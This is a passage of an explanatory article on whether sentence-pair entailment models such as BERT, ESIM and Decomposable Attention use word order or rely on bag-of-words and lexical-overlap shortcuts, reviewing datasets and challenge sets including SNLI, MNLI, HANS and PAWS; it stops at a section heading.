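# Word order in sentence-pair models: do trained entailment systems learn syntax or bag-of-words shortcuts?

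## Textual entailment and the part word order plays in it

One text entails another if a person who took the first to be true would conclude that the second is true as well. Researchers in natural language processing have turned identifying this relation into a task for computers, called textual entailment or natural language inference. A sentence-pair model receives two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if neither holds.

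The task attracted researchers because it requires little output but seems to require a lot of understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that the only hard part for a system is working out what the two sentences mean. For some years entailment scores were a common way to rank language models, but they no longer are. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that GPT-3 was the only major large language model released with an entailment score.

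The meaning of an English sentence depends on the order of its words. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, give the pair "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer". The two sentences contain the same words, but neither entails the other. A model that ignores word order will get this pair wrong, but it may still do well on a test where such pairs are rare.

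### Where the sentence pairs come from

Most of the models in this field learned the task from one of two collections. The older is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included a worked case for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

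- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Workers started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs this way, 550,152 of them for training.

Photo captions are short and describe visible scenes, so they leave out much of English. Williams and her co-authors therefore built the Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, using nearly the same procedure but with premises from ten kinds of text, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. It has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs for checking a model while working on it, and 20,000 pairs for the final test.

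Four workers besides the writer labelled each pair in MNLI's development and test sets, and the majority of the five votes became the official, or "gold", label. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs. The labels record what people would ordinarily conclude, which Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes as looser than strict logical entailment. Some disagreement is unavoidable. For example, "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. In a study of errors by a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of its MNLI predictions and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one.

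Under this procedure, a worker who needs a true sentence quickly can trim the premise, and Min and colleagues suspect that many did. A worker who needs a false one can insert "not" or change a noun. Hardly any workers seem to think of swapping the subject and object. A model can therefore often rely on the lexical overlap heuristic, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that this heuristic gives the right answer for far more pairs in the MNLI training set than it gets wrong.

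A model that uses the shortcut will also do well on a test set written by the same workers under the same instructions. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) therefore distinguishes in-distribution tests from out-of-distribution tests. An in-distribution test uses new examples made in the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples made in a different way, so it can include kinds of sentence that the training data lack. A challenge set is an out-of-distribution test built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers on a known part of it.

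Only five of MNLI's ten genres occur in its training set. Half of the test pairs ("matched") come from those five genres, and half ("mismatched") come from the other five. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. These similar scores don't rule out shortcuts, because only the premises came from new genres. People wrote the hypotheses on request for both halves, so a shortcut that depends on how they write should work about as well on the mismatched half.

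### How a fine-tuned encoder labels a pair

Most of the experiments use BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). It is a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running the calculation on an example, comparing the result with the right answer, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

BERT is trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. It selects 15% of the word pieces, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals of all the selected pieces. The network also learns to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. Pretraining uses no entailment labels. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on labelled pairs such as those in MNLI.

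The program first joins the premise and the hypothesis into a single sequence, with a special marker at the beginning and a separator after each sentence. Each word, or piece of a rarer word, becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). This vector is the sum of three others, which represent the word itself, the sentence it belongs to (first or second), and its position in the sequence.

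The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each of which mixes information between words by an operation called attention. For every word the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one word with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this for all words at once as

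$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns arbitrary scores into positive weights with sum one. Since both sentences sit in one sequence, "paid" in the hypothesis can draw directly on "judge" in the premise. After the last layer, the vector at the opening marker (call it C) stands for the pair as a whole.

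Finally, a linear classifier multiplies C by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the three labels, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning adds only the 3 × 768 = 2,304 parameters in W, but it also adjusts all of the roughly 110 million parameters learned in pretraining. Devlin and colleagues reached 84.6% accuracy on the matched MNLI test set with this model and 86.7% with a larger version.

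Word order enters this calculation only through the position vectors, as a short proof in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) shows. The word vectors are the rows of a matrix X, and P is a matrix that reorders rows. If attention receives PX instead of X, the table of scores S becomes PSPᵀ, which contains the same numbers with rows and columns reordered. Softmax works row by row, so the weights are reordered in the same way, and the output is P times the old output. Each word therefore gets the same vector as before. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the proof to any number of layers by induction. Without position vectors, BERT would therefore compute the same C, and so the same label, for a sentence pair regardless of the order of the words within each sentence.

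The proof holds only if every word attends to every other. Large language models that generate text usually work from left to right, with each word drawing only on itself and earlier words. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that such networks can pick up word order without any position vectors.

BERT has position vectors, so it can use word order. Whether fine-tuning rewards doing so depends on the training pairs.

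### Order-blind models

Let f(p, h) be the output of a model for premise p and hypothesis h. The model is order-blind if

$$f(p,h)=f(p',h')$$

for every rearrangement p′ of the words of p and every rearrangement h′ of the words of h. Words may not cross from one sentence to the other, so an order-blind model can still tell premise from hypothesis. People also call it a bag-of-words model, since all that counts is which words are in each sentence and how often.

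Williams and colleagues trained a simple baseline on MNLI that represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so word order has no effect on the representation. It labelled 64.8% of the matched test pairs correctly, compared with 36.5% for always choosing the most common label. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, reached 66.9%, only about two points higher. Either word order matters little for MNLI pairs or the network made poor use of it, and we can't tell which from these scores alone.

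Order-blindness and the lexical overlap heuristic are distinct, though easily confused. The heuristic is one of many order-blind rules; another is to answer "non-entailment" every time. A network with full access to word order can also learn the heuristic. It will then behave like an order-blind model on the pairs where the heuristic applies, even though its design doesn't require it to.

### The judge and the actor

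The sentence "The judge paid the actor" and its passive, "The actor was paid by the judge", report the same event, so each entails the other. Exchanging subject and object in the active sentence gives "The actor paid the judge", which reports the opposite payment. It and its passive, "The judge was paid by the actor", also entail each other, but neither entails, or is entailed by, either of the first two sentences.

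Given the premise "The judge paid the actor," it is less clear whether "The actor paid the judge" is neutral or a contradiction. Both payments could have happened, but many readers would take the premise to suggest that only the judge paid. McCoy and colleagues therefore merged the two labels into "non-entailment" in their challenge set, HANS, and most later tests of word order do the same.

The table sorts the pairs by the form of each sentence.

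| Premise and hypothesis | An entailed pair | A pair that is not entailed | Are all hypothesis words in the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, active | The judge paid the actor → The judge paid the actor | The judge paid the actor → The actor paid the judge | Yes |
| Active, passive | The judge paid the actor → The actor was paid by the judge | The judge paid the actor → The judge was paid by the actor | No ("was" and "by" are new) |
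| Passive, active | The actor was paid by the judge → The judge paid the actor | The actor was paid by the judge → The actor paid the judge | Yes |
| Passive, passive | The actor was paid by the judge → The actor was paid by the judge | The actor was paid by the judge → The judge was paid by the actor | Yes |

The two premises in each row contain the same words as each other, and so do the two hypotheses. An order-blind model must therefore give both pairs the same label, and one of its two answers will be wrong. The four sentences form sixteen ordered pairs, counting each sentence paired with itself, and exactly half are entailments. An order-blind model gets eight of the sixteen right whatever it has learned.

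A model without access to word order can still use the added "was" and "by" as evidence that a sentence is probably passive, and so treat the rows of the table differently. It might answer "entailment" when one sentence is active and the other passive, and "non-entailment" when both have the same form. But it cannot use the two words to determine who paid, because "by" is there whether the judge or the actor comes after it. For a model that has access to order, the words may act as a signal to use it. Min and colleagues suggest that training on passives could teach a model to attend to word order only when a marker such as "by" is present.

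An order-blind model can get every subject-object swap right by answering "non-entailment" whenever the two sentences contain exactly the same words. It would then also label a sentence as not entailing itself, but a test made up only of swaps would not reveal this. No such shortcut works on the rows that mix active and passive, so they are better evidence that a model uses order at all.

### Reordering that keeps, changes or destroys the meaning

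The passive swaps the positions of the two nouns and adds two words, but keeps the meaning. A model that denies that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The judge paid the actor" has missed this equivalence, possibly because it relies too much on word order. For example, a model that has learned that the first noun is always the one who acts handles active swaps correctly but gets both pairs in the third row of the table wrong. A model can therefore be sensitive to word order without knowing syntax. A correct answer on an entailed passive is also weak evidence of syntactic knowledge by itself, because the lexical overlap heuristic gives the same answer when the premise is the passive sentence.

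A subject-object swap keeps the same words but changes who did what to whom. Models typically fail by answering "entailment", which means drawing a false conclusion from a true sentence. The right label is usually clear, but there are exceptions. If the buyer met the seller, for example, then the seller very likely met the buyer. Min and colleagues produced swaps by rule and accepted that some labels would be wrong for this reason.

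Random shuffling is a different case because it leaves a string with no meaning. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) argue in *UnNatural Language Inference* that a string such as "actor the paid judge the" has no truth conditions (no state of the world would make it true or false), so entailment between such strings is "technically undefined". They describe three ways a model might respond. It could label every shuffled pair neutral, as formal theories of meaning would suggest; it could choose labels at random; or it could keep the original pair's label, as an order-blind model must. In the third case, the model fails to detect that the input is broken. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) proposes an additional class for invalid input, so that the model no longer has to choose among labels that don't fit.

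An order-blind model has all of these faults at once, but a model with access to word order can have some without the others. It could learn to flag scrambled text and still accept every subject-object swap, because a swapped sentence is still grammatical. It could also track subjects and objects correctly in grammatical sentences but keep the original label for a shuffled sentence about boats, bars and restaurants, because that sentence has more or less one sensible reading, which the model can recover from the words alone.

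## Order-blind models and the first tests with the same words in a different order

In 2016 the strongest entailment models were mostly recurrent networks, some with millions of parameters. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, argued that the much simpler method of matching up words between the two sentences is often enough. In their example, Bob "cannot sleep" because of "the thunder and lightning outside". A reader can tell that Bob is awake just by connecting "cannot sleep" with "awake", and that it isn't sunny just by connecting "thunder and lightning" with "sunny". Their model, Decomposable Attention, is order-blind by design because it only does this matching.

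### Attend, compare, aggregate

Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the word vectors of the premise and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ those of the hypothesis. The vectors come from a fixed table, so "judge" has the same vector wherever it appears in a sentence.

In the first step, attend, the model scores every premise word against every hypothesis word:

$$e_{ij}=F(a_i)^{T}F(b_j)$$

F is a small neural network that processes one word at a time. The scores then serve as weights. For each premise word the model computes a weighted average of the hypothesis words, and for each hypothesis word a weighted average of the premise words:

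$$\beta_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(e_{ik})}\,b_j \qquad \alpha_j=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\exp(e_{kj})}\,a_i$$

β represents the part of the hypothesis that corresponds to a given word in the premise. If "judge" in the premise scores highly with "judge" in the hypothesis and poorly with the other hypothesis words, its β will be close to the vector for "judge".

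In the second step, compare, another small network G takes each word together with its counterpart and produces a vector that describes how the two relate:

$$v_{1,i}=G([a_i,\beta_i]) \qquad v_{2,j}=G([b_j,\alpha_j])$$

In the third step, aggregate, the model adds up these vectors for each sentence and passes the two sums to a final classifier H, which gives a score to each label:

$$v_1=\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_{1,i} \qquad v_2=\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_{2,j} \qquad \hat{y}=H([v_1,v_2])$$

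Rearranging the hypothesis gives the model the same vectors b in a different order. Both sums in the formula for β run over all the hypothesis words, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so every β stays the same, and so does every comparison vector for the premise. The vector α for a hypothesis word depends on that word and on the premise, but not on the word's position, so each hypothesis word keeps the same α and the same comparison vector. The sum of these comparison vectors, v₂, therefore stays the same. The same argument applies to rearranging the premise, so in every case H receives the same two vectors and returns the same scores.

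So if the model correctly labels "The judge paid the actor" as entailing itself, it must also label it as entailing "The actor paid the judge". Parikh and colleagues also describe a version with attention within each sentence, which takes some account of the distance between words. The argument doesn't apply to that version, and the results below are for the plain one.

### How well a model can score without word order

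On SNLI, Decomposable Attention reached 86.3% with 382,000 parameters, matching the best earlier result in Parikh and colleagues' comparison, from a recurrent network with 3.4 million. It wrongly answered "entailment" for "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play", as one would expect from a model that ignores word order. But two comparison models with access to word order made the same mistake. Both did correctly reject "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as a description of horses pulling a carriage with a dog in it, while Decomposable Attention did not.

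McCoy and colleagues trained the model on MNLI, whose sentences are more varied, and it scored 72.4%. In the same experiments, SPINN, which builds up each sentence along its grammatical tree, scored 67.0%. ESIM, which runs a recurrent network over each sentence in both directions before aligning their words, scored 77.3%, and BERT scored 84.1%. An MNLI score in the low seventies is therefore no evidence that a model uses word order. A higher score isn't proof either, because a model can also improve by knowing more about words, and BERT learns a great deal about them in pretraining.

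Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, measured the value of word order more directly, using ESIM, a model that can use word order. They trained it on MNLI pairs with the words of each sentence shuffled, then tested it on normal sentences. It scored 73.7%, 2.5 points below the 76.2% it scored after normal training.

They also replaced ESIM's recurrent layers with layers that process each word separately, and accuracy fell further, to 69.0%. The difference between the two results suggests that recurrent layers help in ways that have little to do with order. A network trained on shuffled sentences can still learn to use the surrounding words to interpret each word, while a network without recurrent layers has to match isolated words.

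### Swapped subjects and comparisons

Ordinary test pairs reveal little about whether models use word order, so several groups wrote pairs that no order-blind model could solve. Nie and colleagues took 971 SNLI premises and swapped the subject and object of each to make a hypothesis. Human judges labelled 2% of a sample "entailment". Decomposable Attention gave that answer for 99.7% of the pairs, which is largely expected from its design. The other six models had some access to word order, yet they answered "entailment" for 85% to 97% of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues found that Decomposable Attention got none of the subject-object swaps in HANS right.

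*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used comparisons instead, such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". Comparisons are useful because a computer can generate thousands of them and their labels are rarely in doubt. If the woman is more cheerful than the man, then the man can't be more cheerful than the woman. Each premise has the form "A is more cheerful than B", with varying nouns and adjectives, and each of the three types of hypothesis has 14,670 pairs.

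| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis | Accuracy of averaged word vectors | Accuracy of InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | A is more cheerful than B | B is more cheerful than A | 50.0% | 50.37% |
| More/less | B is less cheerful than A | A is less cheerful than B | 30.24% | 50.35% |
| Not | B is not more cheerful than A | A is not more cheerful than B | 48.98% | 45.24% |

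As with the judge and the actor, an order-blind model can get at most half of the pairs right, and fewer if it sometimes answers "neutral". The order-blind model in the table averages the word vectors of each sentence and classifies the result. It is much weaker than Decomposable Attention, with only 54% on SNLI. Dasgupta and colleagues warn against using such a model to measure what words alone can do, because averaging also loses information about which words the sentence contained. A network that beats it may just retain more of that information.

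The model under test was InferSent, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and turns it into a single vector. At the time, its vectors were among the best for other tasks. Trained on SNLI, it scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set but did no better on the comparisons than an order-blind model could. When both sentences had the same words, it mostly answered "entailment".

Dasgupta and colleagues traced this answer to the training data. Contradictions make up a third of SNLI, but only 8.5% of the thousand pairs whose premise and hypothesis share the largest proportion of words. A model trained on SNLI can therefore learn to treat high word overlap as evidence against contradiction. In contrast, 61% of the pairs with a word in one sentence and its opposite in the other are contradictions, as are 58% of the pairs with a negation. InferSent tended to predict contradiction when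 "less" or "not" appeared in the hypothesis, regardless of the order of the nouns.

InferSent wasn't completely order-blind, however. In the "not" pairs, it answered "entailment" more often for the contradicted hypotheses than for the entailed ones, which have the nouns swapped. The network seems to have treated a change of order as a sign of non-entailment. This rule gives the right answers for the "same words" pairs, so a good score on those pairs alone wouldn't show that a model understands comparisons.

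### Misleading words in ordinary sentences

Swaps and comparisons test one construction at a time, and the sentences can be artificial. Nie and colleagues therefore also searched the existing test sets for pairs in which the words point to the wrong label. They trained a simple classifier on only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the two sentences, without their order, and kept the pairs for which it gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.7. In one pair, the words "not", "standing" and "sitting" suggest a contradiction, though someone who is sitting is not standing.

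SNLI's development set contains 999 such pairs. ESIM labeled 55.3% of them correctly, compared with 88.2% of the whole set. The version trained on shuffled sentences got 45.5%, barely more than the 43.3% from always choosing the most common label. The two versions were 1.4 points apart on the whole set and almost ten points apart on the misleading pairs. ESIM had learned something from word order, but the standard test contained too few pairs where it mattered. Some of the selected pairs probably have doubtful labels, since individual annotators agreed with the official labels 81% of the time, compared with 88% on the whole set.

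If models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment, reducing the overlap should make them predict entailment less often. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) tested this by adding "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. The added words are always true, so the correct labels stay the same, and human annotators agreed with those labels 91% of the time. InferSent's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 50.0%, and the share of its errors that were "neutral" answers rose from 35% to 86%. The best of the other models fell from 74.2% to 47.2%. The models rejected true conclusions because a few words didn't match, which is the opposite of the error that swapping words causes, where a model accepts a false conclusion because of matching words. The odd phrase may also have affected their predictions in other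 ways, so the drop isn't a pure measure of reliance on overlap.

### What additional training pairs can repair

A model with access to word order may fail on swaps only because its training pairs didn't require using it. If so, better training pairs should help. Dasgupta and colleagues set aside 40,000 comparisons for training, about 7% of the size of SNLI's training set. They first trained the finished InferSent model further on the comparisons alone. It reached 99.8% on new comparisons but fell to 56.4% on SNLI. A fresh model trained on SNLI and the comparisons together got more than 99% of the comparisons right and 85.0% of the SNLI pairs, slightly more than the original model.

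InferSent could therefore learn to use word order without lowering its ordinary score. But the new comparisons used the same few sentence patterns as the training pairs, with different words. The result shows that the network had learned those patterns, which a model can do without learning a general rule for subjects and objects.

Nie and colleagues found direct evidence of such narrow learning. Adding subject-object swaps to ESIM's training raised its accuracy on new swaps from 2.1% to 99.1%. In their second test, the premise and hypothesis attach the same adjective to different nouns, so the right answer is usually "neutral". The model trained on swaps improved only from 4.8% to 6.5% on this test, and it answered "contradiction" for 27% of the pairs, up from 10%. Training on the adjective pairs solved the adjective test but did not improve accuracy on the swaps. Naik and colleagues saw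 a similar pattern with their added phrases. A recurrent network trained with "and false is not true" at the end of hypotheses learned to ignore it, but its accuracy collapsed again when the phrase was "green is not red".

The largest early study of such repairs, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), used paraphrases, which are pairs of sentences that mean the same thing and so entail each other. The usual training data were the Quora Question Pairs, a set of about 400,000 pairs. *PAWS* points out that only about 1,000 of these pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and that 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on the Quora data therefore has little chance to learn that "flights from New York to Florida" are different from "flights from Florida to New York".

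The new pairs came from two methods, word swapping and back-translation. In word swapping, a program labels each word or phrase in a real sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, and then rearranges them so that each position still holds the right type. A language model picks the most natural result, and the program discards it if it is much less probable than the original. This turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Swapping mostly yields pairs with different meanings. Back-translation mostly yields paraphrases, by translating a sentence into German and back and keeping results that use nearly the same words, often in another order. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The full collection has 108,463 pairs, from Quora and Wikipedia.

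The table shows the accuracy of six models on ordinary Quora pairs and on the Quora part of PAWS, both after training on ordinary pairs only and after training with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added.

| Model | Access to word order | Ordinary pairs | PAWS, before | PAWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words and two-word sequences | Neighbouring words only | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Decomposable Attention | None | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
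| BiLSTM (recurrent, both directions) | Yes | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | Yes | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| DIIN (compares groups of neighbouring words) | Yes | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | Yes | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Decomposable Attention can't have learned anything about word order from the new pairs, even though training on them raised its accuracy by 34 points. Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 31.3%, which is roughly where all six models started, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 68.7%. Decomposable Attention could make most of its gain just by changing its usual answer. The recurrent models also ended below 68.7%, so their gains aren't evidence that they learned about order either. Only DIIN and BERT clearly exceeded that score. BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5% after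 training on the new pairs.

The Wikipedia part of PAWS is more balanced, with 44% paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues used it to isolate the effect of word order by testing Decomposable Attention with and without a recurrent network in front of it, which makes each word's vector also reflect the words before and after it. Trained on the Wikipedia pairs, the plain version scored 57.1%, about what a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", and the version with the recurrent network scored 68.6%. With 656,000 automatically labelled pairs as additional training, the plain version scored 55.8% and the version with the recurrent network scored 88.8%. BERT scored 90.4% without the additional pairs and 91.9% with them.

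Swapped pairs keep exactly the same words, while back-translated pairs often replace one or two, so a model might have guessed the label from that difference. Decomposable Attention could have done this too, so the plain version's failure suggests that the shortcut doesn't work.

Additional training pairs can fix a model that has access to word order but has learned to ignore it, provided that there are enough of them and the model is powerful enough. No number of pairs can fix an order-blind model, and adding them may make it worse. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, Decomposable Attention's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT and ESIM improved very slightly. A model that must give the same answer to two pairs with opposite labels can get one right only by getting the other wrong, and training Decomposable Attention on the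 added pairs presumably changed its answers to ordinary ones too. But order-blindness can't be the only reason for such losses, because the tree-based SPINN also lost three points.

Improvements to order-aware models also carried over to new text better than Nie and colleagues' results might suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a score that reaches 100 if a model ranks every paraphrase above every non-paraphrase. DIIN scored 46.0 on the Wikipedia pairs after ordinary Quora training, 70.5 with the Quora part of PAWS added, and 92.9 with the Wikipedia part. But the same procedure produced the pairs in both parts, so the transfer from Quora to Wikipedia tested DIIN on new topics, not on new kinds of rearrangement.

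### Role swaps in recent sentence-embedding models

Decomposable Attention and BERT can compare individual words across the two sentences. A sentence-embedding model, like InferSent, first turns each sentence into a vector separately. Search engines use such models widely because they can store the vectors of millions of texts and find the ones closest to a query. Any information about who did what to whom has to fit into that one vector and affect its distance from other vectors.

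*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests this with groups of three sentences, such as "The snake bites the tiger", the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", and the swapped sentence "The tiger bites the snake". A model passes if it rates the original as more similar to the paraphrase than to the swapped sentence. To make the swapped sentence, a program converts the original into a graph of who does what to whom, exchanges two of the participants, and generates a new sentence from the graph.

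An order-blind model would fail on almost every exact swap, since it gives the swapped sentence the same vector as the original. For other models, the test may be easier than it looks because it excludes any swap that an entailment model missed. Li and colleagues used that model to check the generated sentences and kept only those it labelled as contradictions with more than 90% confidence.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages. The embedding model receives an English sentence, an altered version of it, and a translation of the original into another language. It has to rate the translation as closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would be right half the time. Every model failed on some cases, and larger models derived from text generators did no better than small encoders. An added negation was the easiest change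 to detect. Role swaps were harder, about as hard as replacing a word with its opposite or with a more general term.

On one of the three text collections, accuracy was also 15.4% lower on average for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though the program had altered only one sentence in each paragraph. The averages cover all four kinds of change that Michail and colleagues tested, and many languages with little text online, so some of the errors must come from a poor understanding of the translation and would have occurred whatever the program had changed in the English.

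## HANS: a test set on which overlap shortcuts must fail

Each of the early tests covered only one or two constructions, such as swapped subjects or comparisons. A model could fail one of them because it had trouble with that construction, without relying on any general shortcut. McCoy and colleagues therefore began by defining three shortcuts that a model might plausibly learn from MNLI. They then wrote fifteen kinds of sentence pair on which the shortcuts must give wrong answers and fifteen on which they give right ones. Researchers were still using the resulting challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, where NLI stands for natural language inference), in 2026.

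### Three heuristics, each narrower than the last

Each heuristic is a condition for answering "entailment":

- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, in any order.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete unit in the grammatical tree of the premise, such as a clause.

All three often give the right answer.

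| Heuristic | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

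The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because every constituent is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The subsequence heuristic is in turn a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because every such stretch consists of the premise's words. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, "The lawyer danced" is a stretch of "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it isn't a constituent, because "the lawyer" is part of the phrase "near the lawyer" and the senator is the one who danced.

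McCoy and colleagues excluded pairs for one heuristic that also fall under a narrower one, so the heuristics can, in principle, be told apart. A model that follows only the constituent heuristic, and otherwise understands the sentences, would fail only on the constituent pairs. One that follows the subsequence heuristic would also fail on the subsequence pairs, and one that follows the lexical overlap heuristic would fail on all three groups.

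Of the HANS groups, the lexical overlap pairs most clearly require word order. In the constituent pairs, the answer depends on the meaning of a particular word, such as "if", "said" or "probably", which an order-blind model can detect as well as any other model. When McCoy and colleagues trained Decomposable Attention on pairs like those in HANS, it got nearly all of the non-entailed constituent pairs right but only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

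### Why a model might learn them

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies. The count for a broader heuristic includes the counts for the narrower ones.

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap heuristic is right 89% of the time, and the other two about 95%. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the whole training set, so training does little to correct these errors.

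Even those 261 pairs may not count against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops the premise's negation. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

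There is evidence that models learn this second shortcut. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018), a pilot study for HANS, tested five recurrent networks on pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". McCoy and Linzen assembled the premises from subjects, verbs and clauses in MNLI's training set, and kept the 88 pairs that crowdworkers judged sensible and not entailed. The networks got between 3% and 24% of them right. Most of the correct answers were on pairs with a negation word only in the premise, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". Without the negation words, no network got more than 3% right.

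The counts depend on the definition of overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured it as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They found 782 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap in a subset of 66,000 MNLI pairs, three times as many as McCoy and colleagues found in the whole training set. Such pairs are still rare, but perhaps less rare than they appear in the table.

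### Thirty templates

HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed pairs. A template is a pair of sentences with gaps, for example:

The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]. → The [noun 2] [verb].

A program filled each template in 1,000 different ways, which gives 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in total. Exactly half are entailments.

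Templates let McCoy and colleagues rule out two other explanations for a model's answers, the first of which is plausibility. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, whatever the premise was. They therefore chose words so that every noun makes sense as the subject or object of the verbs around it. Judges, doctors and actors can all see, call and help each other, so the hypothesis is as plausible as the premise.

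The other explanation is that the model has never seen a verb used in the relevant way. To understand that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a reader must know that "believed" can take a whole clause as its object. A model that has seen "believed" only in sentences like "I believed the man" can't fairly be expected to know this. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction that a template requires.

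### Reading the scores

Let a be a model's accuracy on the entailed half of HANS and b its accuracy on the non-entailed half. Since the halves are the same size, its overall accuracy is

$$\frac{a+b}{2}$$

Every word of every hypothesis in HANS occurs in the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic therefore always answers "entailment", so its accuracy is 100% on the entailed pairs (a), 0% on the others (b), and 50% overall. Guessing by coin toss also scores 50% overall, with 50% on each half. Picking at random among MNLI's three labels gives the same overall score, with a third of the entailed pairs right and two thirds of the others, because both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as "non-entailment".

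Overall accuracy on HANS exceeds 50% only if the model answers "entailment" more often when that is correct than when it isn't. But it doesn't show whether the errors are mostly on non-entailed pairs, where an overlap heuristic would cause them. For example, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports only overall HANS accuracy for Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. Strengthening parts of the network that help process syntax raised it from 52.3% to 54.9%. A model with 54.9% accuracy might get nearly every entailed pair right and a tenth of the others, which would suggest a strong overlap shortcut, or it might get slightly more than half of each right, which would suggest that it is mostly guessing.

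### The four models

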